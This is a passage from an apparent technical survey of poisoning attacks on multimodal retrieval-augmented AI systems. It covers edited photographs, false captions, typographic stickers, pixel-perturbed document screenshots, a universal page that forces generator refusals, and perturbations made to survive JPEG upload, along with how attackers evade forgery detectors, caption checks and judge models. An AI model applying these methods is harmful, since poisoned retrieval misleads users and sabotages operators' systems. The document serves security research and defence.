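No defence that looks only at the pixels can fully solve this problem, because the same picture would be accurate if the company released a green version next year. Detecting generated images wouldn't fully solve it either, since an honest shop may use them for products it does sell. The embedding is also a poor guide to whether an object is genuine. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (2025) reports that CLIP searches for real objects or for look-alikes often returned a mixture of the two, even with carefully chosen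 prompts.

### Changing one fact in a genuine picture

Dirty-label pairs and the attack without access by Ha and colleagues also use no perturbation, but they rely on false text. In Vis-Poison, from August 2026, Liang and colleagues leave all text unchanged and edit only the picture. The attacker starts with a real picture because a generator working from a description may lose important details. For example, it may draw a generic blue bird when asked for a blue-chinned sapphire.

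Three AI agents then do the work:

1. The planner reads the question, the attacker's answer and the genuine picture, and writes an instruction for the smallest edit that would make the false answer look correct. It can change a sign that is already in the scene but can't add floating words.
2. The editor, an image-editing model, carries out the instruction.
3. The verifier checks whether the new picture clearly supports the false answer. If it doesn't, the planner can use the verifier's feedback to try again.

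One question is about the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup pub in Chester. They are red, but the edited picture shows them as black. One round of this process, run with public models on a single graphics card, produced a usable picture for 4,416 of 6,046 questions.

An attacker has two reasons to leave the text alone. In some systems, the operator's own model writes the captions, which are used only for retrieval, so a false caption from the attacker would never reach the generator. False text is also easier to filter.

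A small edit to an image hardly affects retrieval. If retrieval uses captions, a model captioning a photograph of a rooster describes the whole bird and will probably not mention an extra toe. Retrieval that compares image embeddings directly is also little affected, because one changed detail barely moves the embedding. In a sample of 180 pictures, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited versions was above 0.8 for 98.9%. But when a user asks how many toes a rooster has, the generator's answer depends on the foot, where the edit is.

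Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 of the pictures, each in a knowledge base of 30,000 photographs from MS COCO or Flickr30k. The attacker had black-box access, and the generator received only the top result. An attack counted as an end-to-end success if the poisoned picture ranked first and the generator gave the attacker's answer. The ranges below cover both knowledge bases and several retrieval methods.

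| Generator | End-to-end success | Correct answer without retrieval | Attacker's answer to questions the model got right without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.71% to 61.98% | 50.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.95% to 62.62% | 55.8% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 40.16% to 62.06% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.56% to 61.19% | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 42.94% to 65.40% | 45.0% | 65.1% |
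| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.56% to 60.79% | 54.0% | 62.4% |

The full range, 40.16% to 65.40%, includes only pictures that had passed the verifier. If the questions without a usable picture counted as failures, the range would be roughly 29% to 48%, though more rounds of editing would probably produce usable pictures for some of those questions.

The poisoned entries were also easier to retrieve than they might be in practice, because the knowledge bases contain everyday photographs, few of which are likely to show the pub or bird in question. A real knowledge base might also hold the genuine picture, with almost the same embedding as the edited copy. The edited copy might then rank first only about half the time.

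When the generator received the poisoned picture directly, colour edits such as the green handbag succeeded most often, at an average rate of 86.9%. Edits to the layout of a scene succeeded least often, at 53.9%.

### When the model already knew the answer

Liang and colleagues first tested which questions each generator could answer correctly without any picture. When given the poisoned picture, the generators still gave the attacker's answer to those questions 62.4% of the time on average.

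This figure probably overstates how easily a picture overrides a model's prior knowledge. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since one question is whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars. The prompt also instructed the model to answer "based on the retrieved image", so a model that reported what the picture showed was following instructions. A fairer test would allow the model to answer that the picture conflicts with its prior knowledge.

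However, instructing generators to rely on their memory rather than the picture would reduce the benefit of retrieval. Their reliance on pictures helps the attacker, but it also raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6% when the picture was genuine.

The filters that Liang and colleagues tried caught few of the pictures. TruFor, a 2023 detector of image forgeries, blocked 3.89% of a sample of 180. Captioning the pictures and checking the captions for malicious instructions and factual errors blocked 22.78%. The caption check blocked a much larger share of attacks that rely on false text.

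### Leaving the picture alone and changing its caption

An attacker can also do the reverse and change only an image's *metadata*, such as its caption, tags or the description that a web page gives for it. This suits sites that control their images but let users or staff edit the text. Edemacu and Shokri describe such an attack, MM-MEPA, in *Hidden in the Metadata*. It works on systems that rank an entry by both its image x and its caption t:

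score = α cos( h(q), f(x) ) + (1 − α) cos( h(q), h(t) )

Here f and h are the image and text encoders, as before, and α sets the weight of the image. The attacker can't change the first term, so the attack looks for a caption that solves

maximise cos( h(q), h(t) ) subject to cos( f(x), h(t) ) ≥ τ

GPT-4.1 mini writes several captions that each state a plausible false answer. The attacker discards captions whose similarity to the image falls below the threshold τ, because they are not close enough to the image to pass a consistency check. Of the rest, the attacker keeps the one closest to the query. In one example, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the false answer in the caption is studs.

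The attacker doesn't know the retriever, so the similarities have to come from another encoder. Edemacu and Shokri don't say which encoder they used, so the tests may not have been fully black-box.

They added one false caption per question to the MMQA and WebQA benchmarks, which have 230 and 2,511 questions. The generator read one entry on MMQA and two on WebQA. The table shows five of the 16 combinations they tested. The last column is their success rate, the share of answers that appear word for word in the false caption.

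| Questions | Retriever and generator | False caption retrieved | Correct answers, before attack | Correct answers, after attack | Answer appears in false caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | CLIP, LLaVA | 40.4% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 40.1% |
| MMQA | SigLIP, BLIP-2 | 86.5% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 91.6% |
| WebQA | CLIP, LLaVA | 89.1% | 38.3% | 7.9% | 52.4% |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP, BLIP-2 | 94.1% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 66.7% |
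| WebQA | SigLIP, BLIP-2 | 11.4% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 25.4% |

The headline rate of over 91% comes from a system that was weak even before the attack, when SigLIP retrieved the right image for only 15.2% of the MMQA questions. The success measure also counts too many answers. In the last row, 25.4% of answers counted as successes, although the system retrieved the false caption for only 11.4% of questions. A short answer can match a word in the caption by chance. The fall in correct answers is better evidence, and on WebQA it was about 30 percentage points with every retriever except SigLIP.

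Edemacu and Shokri tested two defences, and neither helped much. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate for CLIP and LLaVA on MMQA only from 40.1% to 37.6%. Comparing each caption with its image failed because the false captions were about as similar to the images as the genuine ones. The attack selects captions for this similarity, but the check would be weak anyway, because replacing "stud earrings" with "hoop earrings" barely changes the embedding of a whole caption. The two researchers suggest comparing captions with particular regions of the image, or using several retrievers and filtering out entries on which the retrievers disagree.

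### Words written in the picture

A *typographic attack* puts misleading words into an image. Goh and colleagues first described the problem in CLIP in 2021, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026). If someone sticks a note with the word "taxi" next to a clock, the image's embedding moves towards "taxi".

This attack falls between the other two kinds. The note does say "taxi", so the encoder is right to represent the word, but the encoder gives it so much weight that it may rank "taxi" above "clock". A person sees both the note and the clock and isn't confused.

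CLIP-type models probably learn this from their training captions. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) examined data from LAION, a public collection of web images used to train OpenCLIP. More than half of the images contained text, and about 60% of those images' captions repeated at least one of the words shown. A model could therefore often match an image with its caption by reading the text in the image.

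In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes with an object and an unrelated handwritten word on a sticky note. They also made versions with the word covered and versions with the word added digitally. Each model had to choose between the object and the word. Across 99 image-text encoders, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows some of the encoders, followed by models that generate answers.

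| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Both LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder, so the larger language model apparently makes up for much of the encoder's error. It can't do so in retrieval, because the encoder ranks the images before the generator receives any.

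Fooling a model that chooses between two labels is easier than fooling a search, because the picture of the clock must also outrank photographs of real taxis to appear under "taxi". Some evidence suggests that words written on a picture can affect product rankings. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal Product Retrieval in E-Commerce by Reversing Typographic Attacks*, wrote accurate titles and descriptions onto product pictures and reported better retrieval. A dishonest seller could try the same with a rival's product name.

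Recent defences recover much of the lost accuracy. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tested five OpenCLIP models, which averaged 81.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs and between 45.6% and 57.7% on four sets of attacked ones. They identified the attention heads, small components of the encoder, that respond mainly to written text, and stopped those heads from drawing on the image patches. This raised accuracy on the attacked sets to between 69.9% and 82.4% and lowered it by one point on ordinary photographs. But the test on ordinary photographs measured object recognition, and an encoder that ignores text might do worse in searches for book covers, signs or brand names.

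In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested two multimodal language models on 600 attacked images. The models averaged 57.1% accuracy under attack and 88.9% on the clean images. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the look of the words in the attacked images raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%.

QuISE makes two edited copies of an image, replacing suspicious words with a different irrelevant word in each, and accepts the new answer only if both copies lead to it. It corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused. However, it uses the user's question to choose which words to replace, so an operator couldn't apply it to a whole gallery in advance.

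### Checking sources instead of pixels

A robust encoder is trained so that f(x + δ) stays close to f(x) whenever ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. These attacks can work even when that condition holds. Turning a black bag green can change a pixel value by 100 levels, while a typical ε is 8 or 16, and a sticky note changes the pixels it covers by similar amounts. A false caption doesn't change the image at all, so δ = 0. An encoder also shouldn't ignore large colour changes, since shoppers search by colour.

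Checking *provenance* (where an item came from and who has changed it) may help more. An operator could record who wrote each caption and hold back edits from unknown accounts. A digital signature can show who published a picture and whether anyone has altered it since, but it can't show that the picture is true, and many honest uploads will have no signature.

An operator could also check whether independent sources agree. If several publishers' photographs of the Bull & Stirrup show red downspouts, a single picture with black ones deserves a closer look. Liang and colleagues gave generators three pictures instead of one, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 70.6% to 63.1%. But the two extra pictures came from a collection of everyday photographs and probably showed something else, so this did not really test agreement between sources.

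An attacker could respond by publishing the edited picture on several sites, and genuine photographs may differ because the pub has been repainted. Comparing pictures wouldn't expose the green handbag either, because a bag can come in several colours. The operator would need the manufacturer's list of colours.

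## Poisoned page images in document retrieval

Encoders that read the words in a picture are a problem for photograph search but useful for document search. In *screenshot retrieval*, the operator stores and embeds an image of each page instead of extracting its text. The system keeps charts and layout, and it needs no text recognition or separate software for tables. Users still type their questions, and in a multimodal RAG system the generator reads the retrieved pages as images.

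Because the encoder reads pixels, an attacker can run projected gradient descent on a page without changing a word of it.

### One vector per page or many

DSE (Document Screenshot Embedding), a retriever from 2024, computes one vector for the whole page and one for the query, as CLIP does. ColPali, from the same year, computes a vector for each small patch of the page and each token of the query. For token vectors qᵢ and patch vectors dⱼ, all of length 1, its score is

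score = Σᵢ maxⱼ ( qᵢ · dⱼ )

For each query token, ColPali finds the page patch that matches it best, then adds up the scores of these matches. Researchers call this *late interaction* because ColPali compares the query with the page only after encoding each separately.

Suppose a user searches for "refund deadline", and the vectors of the two tokens are orthogonal. An attacker wants a phone advertisement to outrank the company's refund policy.

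| Page | Best match for "refund" | Best match for "deadline" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Advertisement, unaltered | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One patch aimed at "refund" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| One patch aimed halfway between the tokens | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.41 |
| Two patches, one aimed at each token | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

No single patch can score more than 1.41 here, so the attacker needs at least two patches. Longer queries widen the gap between a single patch and a genuine page. With ten unrelated tokens, one patch can score at most √10, or about 3.2, while a genuine page that matched each token as well as the refund policy does would score about 7.8.

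This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. A page has hundreds of patches and the attacker can alter all of them, so a few patches designed to match a known query may be enough. Preparing patches for the words of every possible query is much harder. The example also simplifies the encoder. A real encoder computes each patch's vector partly from the rest of the page, so a change in one place can affect many vectors.

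### Altered pages among 1.2 million screenshots

Pixel attacks on these retrievers date from January 2025, when Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, tested three white-box methods on DSE and ColPali:

- Direct optimisation changes the pixels of the page itself.
- Noise optimisation computes a separate noise pattern and adds it to the page.
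- Mask optimisation shrinks the page, puts a white margin around it and changes only the margin, so the original content stays intact.

The attacker can limit how many pixels each step changes or how wide the margin is. But the paper sets no perturbation budget, such as 8/255, so a pixel can change a lot over the 3,000 steps.

Zhuang and colleagues used Wiki-SS-NQ, a collection of about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages, as the gallery. In each main test, they added one altered page, made from one of the 100 pages that ranked lowest for the test questions overall.

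The first attacks targeted groups of ten similar questions that the attacker knew in advance. The altered page ranked first for every question, with all three methods and on both retrievers. In a smaller test with one starting page, the altered page always reached the top five when each step used only the largest 0.5% to 1% of the gradient values, or when the margin was 3%. In this test, the attack needed smaller changes on ColPali than on DSE.

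They then turned pages into hubs by optimising them on about 30,000 training questions, and tested them on 3,610 others. The table shows the share of test questions for which the altered page reached each rank. These figures come from the settings where the changes are most visible, with either no limit on the number of altered pixels or a 20% margin.

| Retriever | Method | First | Top 10 | Top 100 |
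|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | Direct | 11.8% | 41.9% | 70.0% |
| DSE | Noise | 11.4% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| DSE | Mask | 10.8% | 40.0% | 68.0% |
| ColPali | Direct | 10.3% | 26.4% | 52.0% |
| ColPali | Noise | 2.1% | 8.9% | 27.9% |
| ColPali | Mask | 2.7% | 9.9% | 28.3% |

ColPali resisted the noise and mask methods much better than DSE did, but it ranked the altered page first almost as often as DSE under direct optimisation. Zhuang and colleagues attribute ColPali's resistance to its more complex scoring but didn't test this. Their explanation fits the two-token example, since a page aimed at thousands of questions has to match many more words than a page aimed at ten similar ones.

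They also write that screenshot retrievers are more vulnerable than text-only ones, but they report no results for a text retriever. The claim can't be true of every text retriever, because Zhong and colleagues' single passage reached the top 20 on Contriever more often than these pages reached the top 100 on either screenshot retriever. Contriever is an easy target, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that vulnerability to poisoning varies substantially between text retrievers.

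Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the attack works on unfamiliar documents by adding pages optimised on the Wikipedia questions to ten other collections from ViDoRe, a document retrieval benchmark. With direct optimisation on DSE, one page reached the top five for 69.2% of queries in one collection and for less than 0.1% in another. ColPali was more vulnerable than DSE in six of the ten collections, so its greater resistance on Wikipedia may not apply elsewhere.

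Adding 100 pages instead of one raised most of these rates, but partly because the collections are small. The artificial intelligence collection, for example, has about 1,000 pages, so if a retriever ranked pages at random, at least one of the 100 added pages would be in the top five for about 38% of queries. At least one altered page was in the top five for 54% of queries on DSE and only 30% on ColPali.

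### One page for both the retriever and the generator

Zhuang and colleagues attacked only the retriever. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues add one altered page that has to meet both the retrieval and the generation condition. They look for a page x that minimises 2R + G, where

R = Σ sim(other query, x) − Σ sim(target query, x)

G = −Σ log P(attacker's answer to target query) − Σ log P(correct answer to other query)

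Lowering R brings the page closer to the target queries and moves it away from the others. Lowering G makes the generator give the attacker's answer to the target queries but still answer the others correctly. The attack starts from a page irrelevant to all the queries and runs for 250 steps at a budget of 8/255.

The choice of target queries determines the kind of attack. In *targeted disinformation*, the attacker wants a particular false answer to one or a few queries. In a *universal denial-of-service attack*, the attacker wants the generator to answer every query with "I will not reply to you!" Every query is then a target, so the terms for other queries disappear.

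Shereen and colleagues ran their main tests on the ViDoRe collection about artificial intelligence, which has 1,000 pages and 100 queries. They used three encoders: CLIP ViT-L/14 from 2021, and GME and ColPali from 2024. GME, like CLIP, gives each page one vector. The three generators, SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, are small models available by 2025.

ASR-R here is the share of target queries for which the system retrieves the altered page. Shereen and colleagues score answers by how similar the generated answer's embedding is to that of the attacker's answer, and a verbatim match scores 1. In most tests, they give the generator the altered page whether or not the retriever found it, so a high answer score doesn't mean that the whole attack worked.

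### False answers to one question

The table shows the results for one target query. In each retrieval column, the first figure is how often the altered page ranked first, and the second is how often it ranked in the top five. The ranges cover the three generators, and in the last column they also cover the encoders.

| Attacker's method | CLIP | GME | ColPali | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
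| White-box | 100%, 100% | 60–80%, 100% | 40–60%, 80–100% | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| Several surrogates, including the attacked models | 100%, 100% | 0%, 20% | 40%, 60% | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| Surrogates without the attacked models | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.47 on average |
| Picture generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 60%, 100% | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Picture generated by GPT-5 | 40%, 40% | 40%, 40% | 20%, 40% | about 0.63 to 0.88 |

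These percentages are coarse because they come from one query and apparently five attempts, so 60% means three successes. Even attacks that failed to transfer had answer scores of about 0.46, probably because a true and a false answer to the same question share many words. The lowest white-box score, 0.55 with ColPali and InternVL3, is therefore hardly a success.

An attacker who knew the encoder but not the generator got the poisoned page ranked first 76% of the time on average, though the generator's answers stayed close to the baseline.

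The generated pictures contained readable text, which the encoder could match to the query. Gemini's pictures did at least as well at retrieval as white-box perturbations on all three encoders, but they rarely produced the false answer. GPT-5's pictures produced it more often but did worse at retrieval. The attacker needed no model weights, but the published prompt to the image generator includes which encoder, answering model and dataset the system uses.

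The attack became harder when Shereen and colleagues aimed one page at five related queries. With white-box access, the page ranked first for 80% to 88% of the queries on CLIP, 20% to 24% on GME and 12% to 20% on ColPali. Generated pictures ranked first for only 1%. Zhuang and colleagues had reached 100% on ColPali with groups of ten questions, but their attack did not limit pixel changes or have to fool a generator.

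The choice of query or collection may also matter. Shereen and colleagues repeated the one-query attack on a second collection, 1,538 pages from restaurant companies' sustainability reports. White-box attacks on this collection put the altered page first every time on all three encoders.

### A refusal for every question

For the universal attack, Shereen and colleagues optimised the page on 80 of the 100 queries and tested it on the other 20. These are the white-box results:

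| Encoder | Correct page first, before attack | Altered page first | Altered page in top five | Similarity to the refusal, if the generator reads the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 90–98% | 99–100% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| GME | 58% | 0% | 13–19% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| ColPali | 67% | 0% | 5–6% | 0.44 to 0.97 |

The generator nearly always refused to answer once it was given the poisoned page, so the main obstacle to the attack on GME and ColPali was getting the page retrieved. On the sustainability reports, the page ranked first for 71% to 73% of queries with CLIP, 4% to 5% with ColPali and none with GME.

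The attack mostly failed, even on CLIP, when the attacker did not know exactly what system was in use. A single page optimised for several encoders and generators, including the ones the system used, ranked first for only 7% of queries on CLIP. Pages optimised on other models never reached the top five, and neither did generated pictures.

Shereen and colleagues suggest that CLIP is vulnerable because of its modality gap. In their plots, CLIP's queries form a cluster separate from the pages, so one image can be close to all the queries. The queries and pages of GME and ColPali are mixed together, which leaves no single point close to all the queries. This explanation agrees with the results on hubs, although plots that compress hundreds of dimensions into two can distort distances.

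CLIP is also easier to attack because it wasn't trained for document retrieval. It ranks the correct page first for only 21% of queries, so the altered page can outrank other pages more easily.

To test whether late interaction protects ColPali, Shereen and colleagues replaced the maximum in its score with an average. The altered page then ranked first for 25% of queries instead of none. But ColPali wasn't trained with this scoring, so the change may also have made genuine pages rank worse. Late interaction also can't explain why GME, which uses a single vector per page, resisted the attack.

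DSE also represents each page as a single vector, yet altered pages ranked first for over 10% of questions in a gallery of 1.2 million pages. That attacker had far more training questions, had no limit on how much it could change the pixels, and needed to fool only the retriever. GME might be just as vulnerable to an attacker with the same advantages.

### Three defences

Shereen and colleagues tested their white-box attacks against three defences. The first gives the generator five pages instead of one, so that the genuine pages might outweigh the altered one. With CLIP and SmolVLM, this reduced the targeted attack's answer score from 1.00 to −0.05, but the score recovered to 0.57 when the attacker prepared for five pages. The universal attack's score fell from 0.93 to −0.02 and recovered to 0.54.

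On GME and ColPali, the adapted attacks still had average scores close to zero or below when the generator read five pages. In the same test, the reported score of 0.98 for the universal attack on ColPali with one retrieved page is hard to trust, because ColPali never ranked the attack's page first in the main results.

The second defence uses another multimodal model to judge whether the retrieved page and the answer are each relevant, and whether the answer agrees with the page. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B or InternVL3-2B as the judge, attacked answers almost never passed. SmolVLM performed poorly, rating the altered page relevant 63% of the time in targeted attacks.

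An attacker who knows which judge the system uses can include its verdict in the attack's objective. This raised the average pass rates in targeted attacks to between 79% and 87% with InternVL3 and to 100% with Qwen. Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't make the system more robust. That seems too pessimistic, because a page optimised against one judge did not pass the others. An operator who keeps the choice of judge secret could still benefit, though every answer would require extra computation.

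The third defence rewords each query before retrieval. On CLIP, the universal page still ranked first for 93% to 96% of reworded queries. The targeted page kept a rate of 100% on CLIP and 80% on GME, but its rate on ColPali fell to 20%. Rewording also made ordinary searches slightly worse. On ColPali, for example, the correct page ranked first for 61% of queries instead of 67%.

### Can noise hide on a white page?

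Noise is easier to see on a page's blank background than in a photograph, where texture can hide some of it. White pixels already have the maximum value of 255, so a budget of 8/255 can only darken them, to 247 at the lowest. This leaves a faint speckle around the text.

Shereen and colleagues describe their altered pages as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they support this with examples rather than a test on viewers. In Sen and colleagues' tests on photographs, people comparing an image with the original noticed weaker noise than Shereen and colleagues allow. Noise is probably easier to see on a white page than in a photograph.

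Zhuang and colleagues' pages are more visibly altered. They found that noise optimisation made a page look blurry, which a reader might blame on slow loading. The concentrated noise from the other methods was far more conspicuous. A strange-looking page may put readers off, so the results for thousands of unseen questions matter less to a company promoting its own page than to someone who only wants to damage the search results.

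In a RAG system, users may never see the page, so the attacker mainly has to hide the noise from the operator's checks. Software could find it more easily than a person could. A page exported from a word processor has large areas of exactly the same white, which the noise would break up. An operator could flag pages without such areas, though scanned paper would cause many false alarms. An attacker could evade this check by starting from a scan or changing only the letters and pictures.

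### Newer document retrievers

No published study appears to have tested these pixel attacks on the page retrievers that followed ColPali. *DocPC* (2026) lists several of them, including ColQwen, which has a stronger image model, and Light-ColPali and DocPruner, which store fewer vectors per page. Storing fewer vectors could help an attacker by reducing the number of separate matches that make up a genuine page's score. It could also weaken the attack if the system discards or merges the altered patches.

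*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) studies how to reconstruct pages from their stored vectors, a threat to confidentiality rather than ranking. Liang and colleagues included a newer encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, in their tests, but they used edited photographs instead of document pages.

An attacker can also use the page to give the generator instructions in plain words. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compared such commands in page images with the same commands in text. On a Qwen model, one type of command initially succeeded 37 percentage points less often in an image than in text. When the attacker could try eight versions, the gap shrank to about three points.

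## Whether perturbations survive compression, resizing and upload

Most success rates for pixel attacks are for cases where the encoder reads exactly the pixels the attacker computed. Real sites usually process an uploaded image in several steps first, and each step can weaken the perturbation. In one test, WeChat's processing cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 20%. But an attacker who simulates the processing while computing the perturbation can recover much of the loss.

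### From upload to embedding

An uploaded photograph typically goes through these steps:

1. The site converts the file to its preferred format, often JPEG.
2. It shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit.
3. It may sharpen the image or adjust it in other ways.
4. It saves a compressed copy and often several thumbnails, some of them cropped.
5. The retrieval system takes one of these copies and resizes it to fit the encoder.

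Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, report that Facebook shrinks images larger than 2,048 pixels, applies an enhancement filter and compresses the result as JPEG. Researchers inferred these steps by comparing uploaded images with the downloaded copies, and they still don't know exactly what the filter does. Liu and colleagues estimate that the usual JPEG quality setting, out of 100, is 92 on Facebook, 85 on QQ and 58 on WeChat. These settings may have changed since 2023.

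The last step is easier to check for a public encoder. CLIP's released code shrinks an image until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then keeps only the central square. A 2,048 by 1,536 pixel photograph loses a quarter of its width, and each remaining pixel combines about 47 original pixels. A perturbation that alternates from one pixel to the next almost disappears in this averaging.

An attacker can avoid that loss by computing the perturbation at 224 by 224 pixels and enlarging it to fit the photograph. Shrinking the photograph then roughly restores the original perturbation. Enlarging also makes the pattern coarser, which helps it survive JPEG compression.

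Whether a perturbation survives also depends on which copy of the image the operator chooses to embed. Compressing the displayed copy doesn't affect the attack if the system embeds the original upload, but a small thumbnail may have lost much of the perturbation.

### What JPEG removes

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth gradients to fine checks. For a block with brightness values p(x, y), the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v is

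F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) cos( (2x + 1)uπ/16 ) cos( (2y + 1)vπ/16 )

where C is 1/√2 for a frequency of 0 and 1 otherwise. JPEG then rounds each strength to a multiple of a fixed step Q:

stored value = Q × round( F / Q )

JPEG loses most of the information in this rounding, as Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018) explain in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*. JPEG rounds fine patterns in larger steps because people notice them less. Many perturbations consist largely of fine patterns, so the rounding affects them strongly.

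Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard to a plain grey block, making each pixel 3 levels lighter or darker. The largest coefficient is about 20. At quality 75, the standard step for that frequency is 50, so the coefficient rounds to zero, as do all the smaller ones, and the checkerboard disappears. With a change of 8 levels, the largest coefficient is about 53, which rounds to 50, so most of the pattern survives.

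The table applies the same calculation to the estimated platform settings.

| JPEG quality | Step for the finest pattern | Weakest checkerboard that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 92 (Facebook) | 16 | ±2 levels |
| 85 (QQ) | 30 | ±3 levels |
| 75 | 50 | ±4 levels |
| 58 (WeChat) | 83 | ±7 levels |

Coarser patterns survive much more easily. If the left half of a block is one level lighter and the right half one level darker, the largest coefficient is about 7. The step for that frequency at quality 75 is 6, so the pattern survives.

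Rounding can also strengthen a perturbation. A checkerboard of ±4 has a coefficient of about 26, which rounds up to 50 at quality 75. A real photograph's texture adds to each coefficient before rounding, so a weak perturbation may survive in some blocks and vanish in others.

### Early tests of JPEG as a defence

The first experiments fit this arithmetic. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) altered ImageNet photographs with a one-step gradient attack, compressed them at quality 75, and measured the probability that OverFeat, a 2013 image classifier, gave to its original answer. That probability averaged about 0.6 for unaltered photographs and fell below 0.15 after a perturbation of 1/255. Compression brought it back to just over 0.4, but hardly helped against perturbations of 5/255 or 10/255.

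They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as compression. They shuffled the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added them to the altered images, but this did not improve the classifier's performance. JPEG evidently helps because of the particular patterns it removes.

Heavier compression can weaken larger perturbations. Aydemir and colleagues attacked Inception v3, another image classifier, with an iterative attack at 15/255, which cut its accuracy to 1.6%. Light JPEG compression raised accuracy only to 3.1%, while much heavier compression raised it to 45.2%. The heaviest of their four settings raised it to only 39.3%, because it also damaged the pictures.

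These tests used classifiers and attackers who ignored compression. An attacker who expects compression can prepare for it.

### Optimising through the processing

The attacker can apply the expected processing to the image at every step of projected gradient descent. For a retrieval attack, the objective becomes

maximise average over T of cos( f(T(x + δ)), z ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where each T is one possible version of the processing, such as a particular resize followed by a particular JPEG quality. The attacker tries several versions because the real settings are uncertain. A perturbation that works only at one exact size or quality scores poorly on this average, so the optimisation favours patterns that survive them all.

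JPEG's rounding causes the same difficulty as the sign function in hash codes, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Liu and colleagues replace it with a smoother approximation:

round(v) ≈ r + (v − r)³, where r is the nearest whole number to v

For the weaker checkerboard at quality 75, v is about 0.39. True rounding gives 0 with a gradient of 0, while the approximation gives 0.06 with a gradient of about 0.47. From this nonzero gradient, the attacker can tell that strengthening the pattern would help it survive.

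Real platforms do more than compress, so Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the rest. They uploaded 3,000 altered images to a platform, downloaded the processed copies and trained the network to reproduce the differences. Their attack then passes the image through this simulated platform and maximises

λ × classifier's error on the original image + (1 − λ) × classifier's error on the processed image

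The first part keeps the attack effective if the image reaches the classifier unprocessed. The simulation was clearly worse with 1,000 training pairs and only slightly better with 5,000.

### Success before and after upload

Liu and colleagues uploaded altered photographs to Facebook (200 images), QQ (50) and WeChat (100), then tested the downloaded copies. The attacks were white-box and untargeted, and an attack succeeded if the image classifier VGG-19 mislabeled the image.

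| Platform | Budget | Ordinary PGD, before upload | Ordinary PGD, after upload | PGD with simulated platform, before upload | PGD with simulated platform, after upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1/255 | 98% | 45% | 99% | 93% |
| QQ | 2/255 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 60% |
| WeChat | 3/255 | 100% | 20% | 92% | 64% |

Ordinary PGD lost most of its effect on QQ and WeChat, but the simulation recovered more than half of the lost successes on each platform. Fewer ordinary perturbations survived on QQ than on WeChat, even though QQ apparently compresses less, so JPEG quality doesn't fully explain the losses. The smaller perturbation budget or QQ's other processing may be responsible for the difference.

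A one-step gradient attack survived better than ordinary PGD with the same budget. It still succeeded 81.5% of the time after upload to Facebook. PGD's 40 small steps may have fitted the perturbation too closely to the exact pixels.

These budgets are all well below the 8/255 or 16/255 common in retrieval studies, so surviving an upload doesn't always require very visible noise. But heavier processing requires stronger changes. In a separate test, an attack that tries to keep the total change small succeeded on 70% of images after Facebook and 65% after WeChat, but the WeChat images needed about five times as much change. For a 224-by-224 image, that larger change would be a root-mean-square change of about 1.9 levels, close to the point where Sen and colleagues' participants noticed a PGD perturbation beside the original.

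The attacker also needs to know which platform the image will be uploaded to. PGD images prepared for Facebook succeeded 93% of the time after upload to Facebook, but only 25% after WeChat and 26% after QQ. Ordinary PGD images with the same perturbation budget reached 19.5% on WeChat and 21% on QQ, so simulating the wrong platform helped very little.

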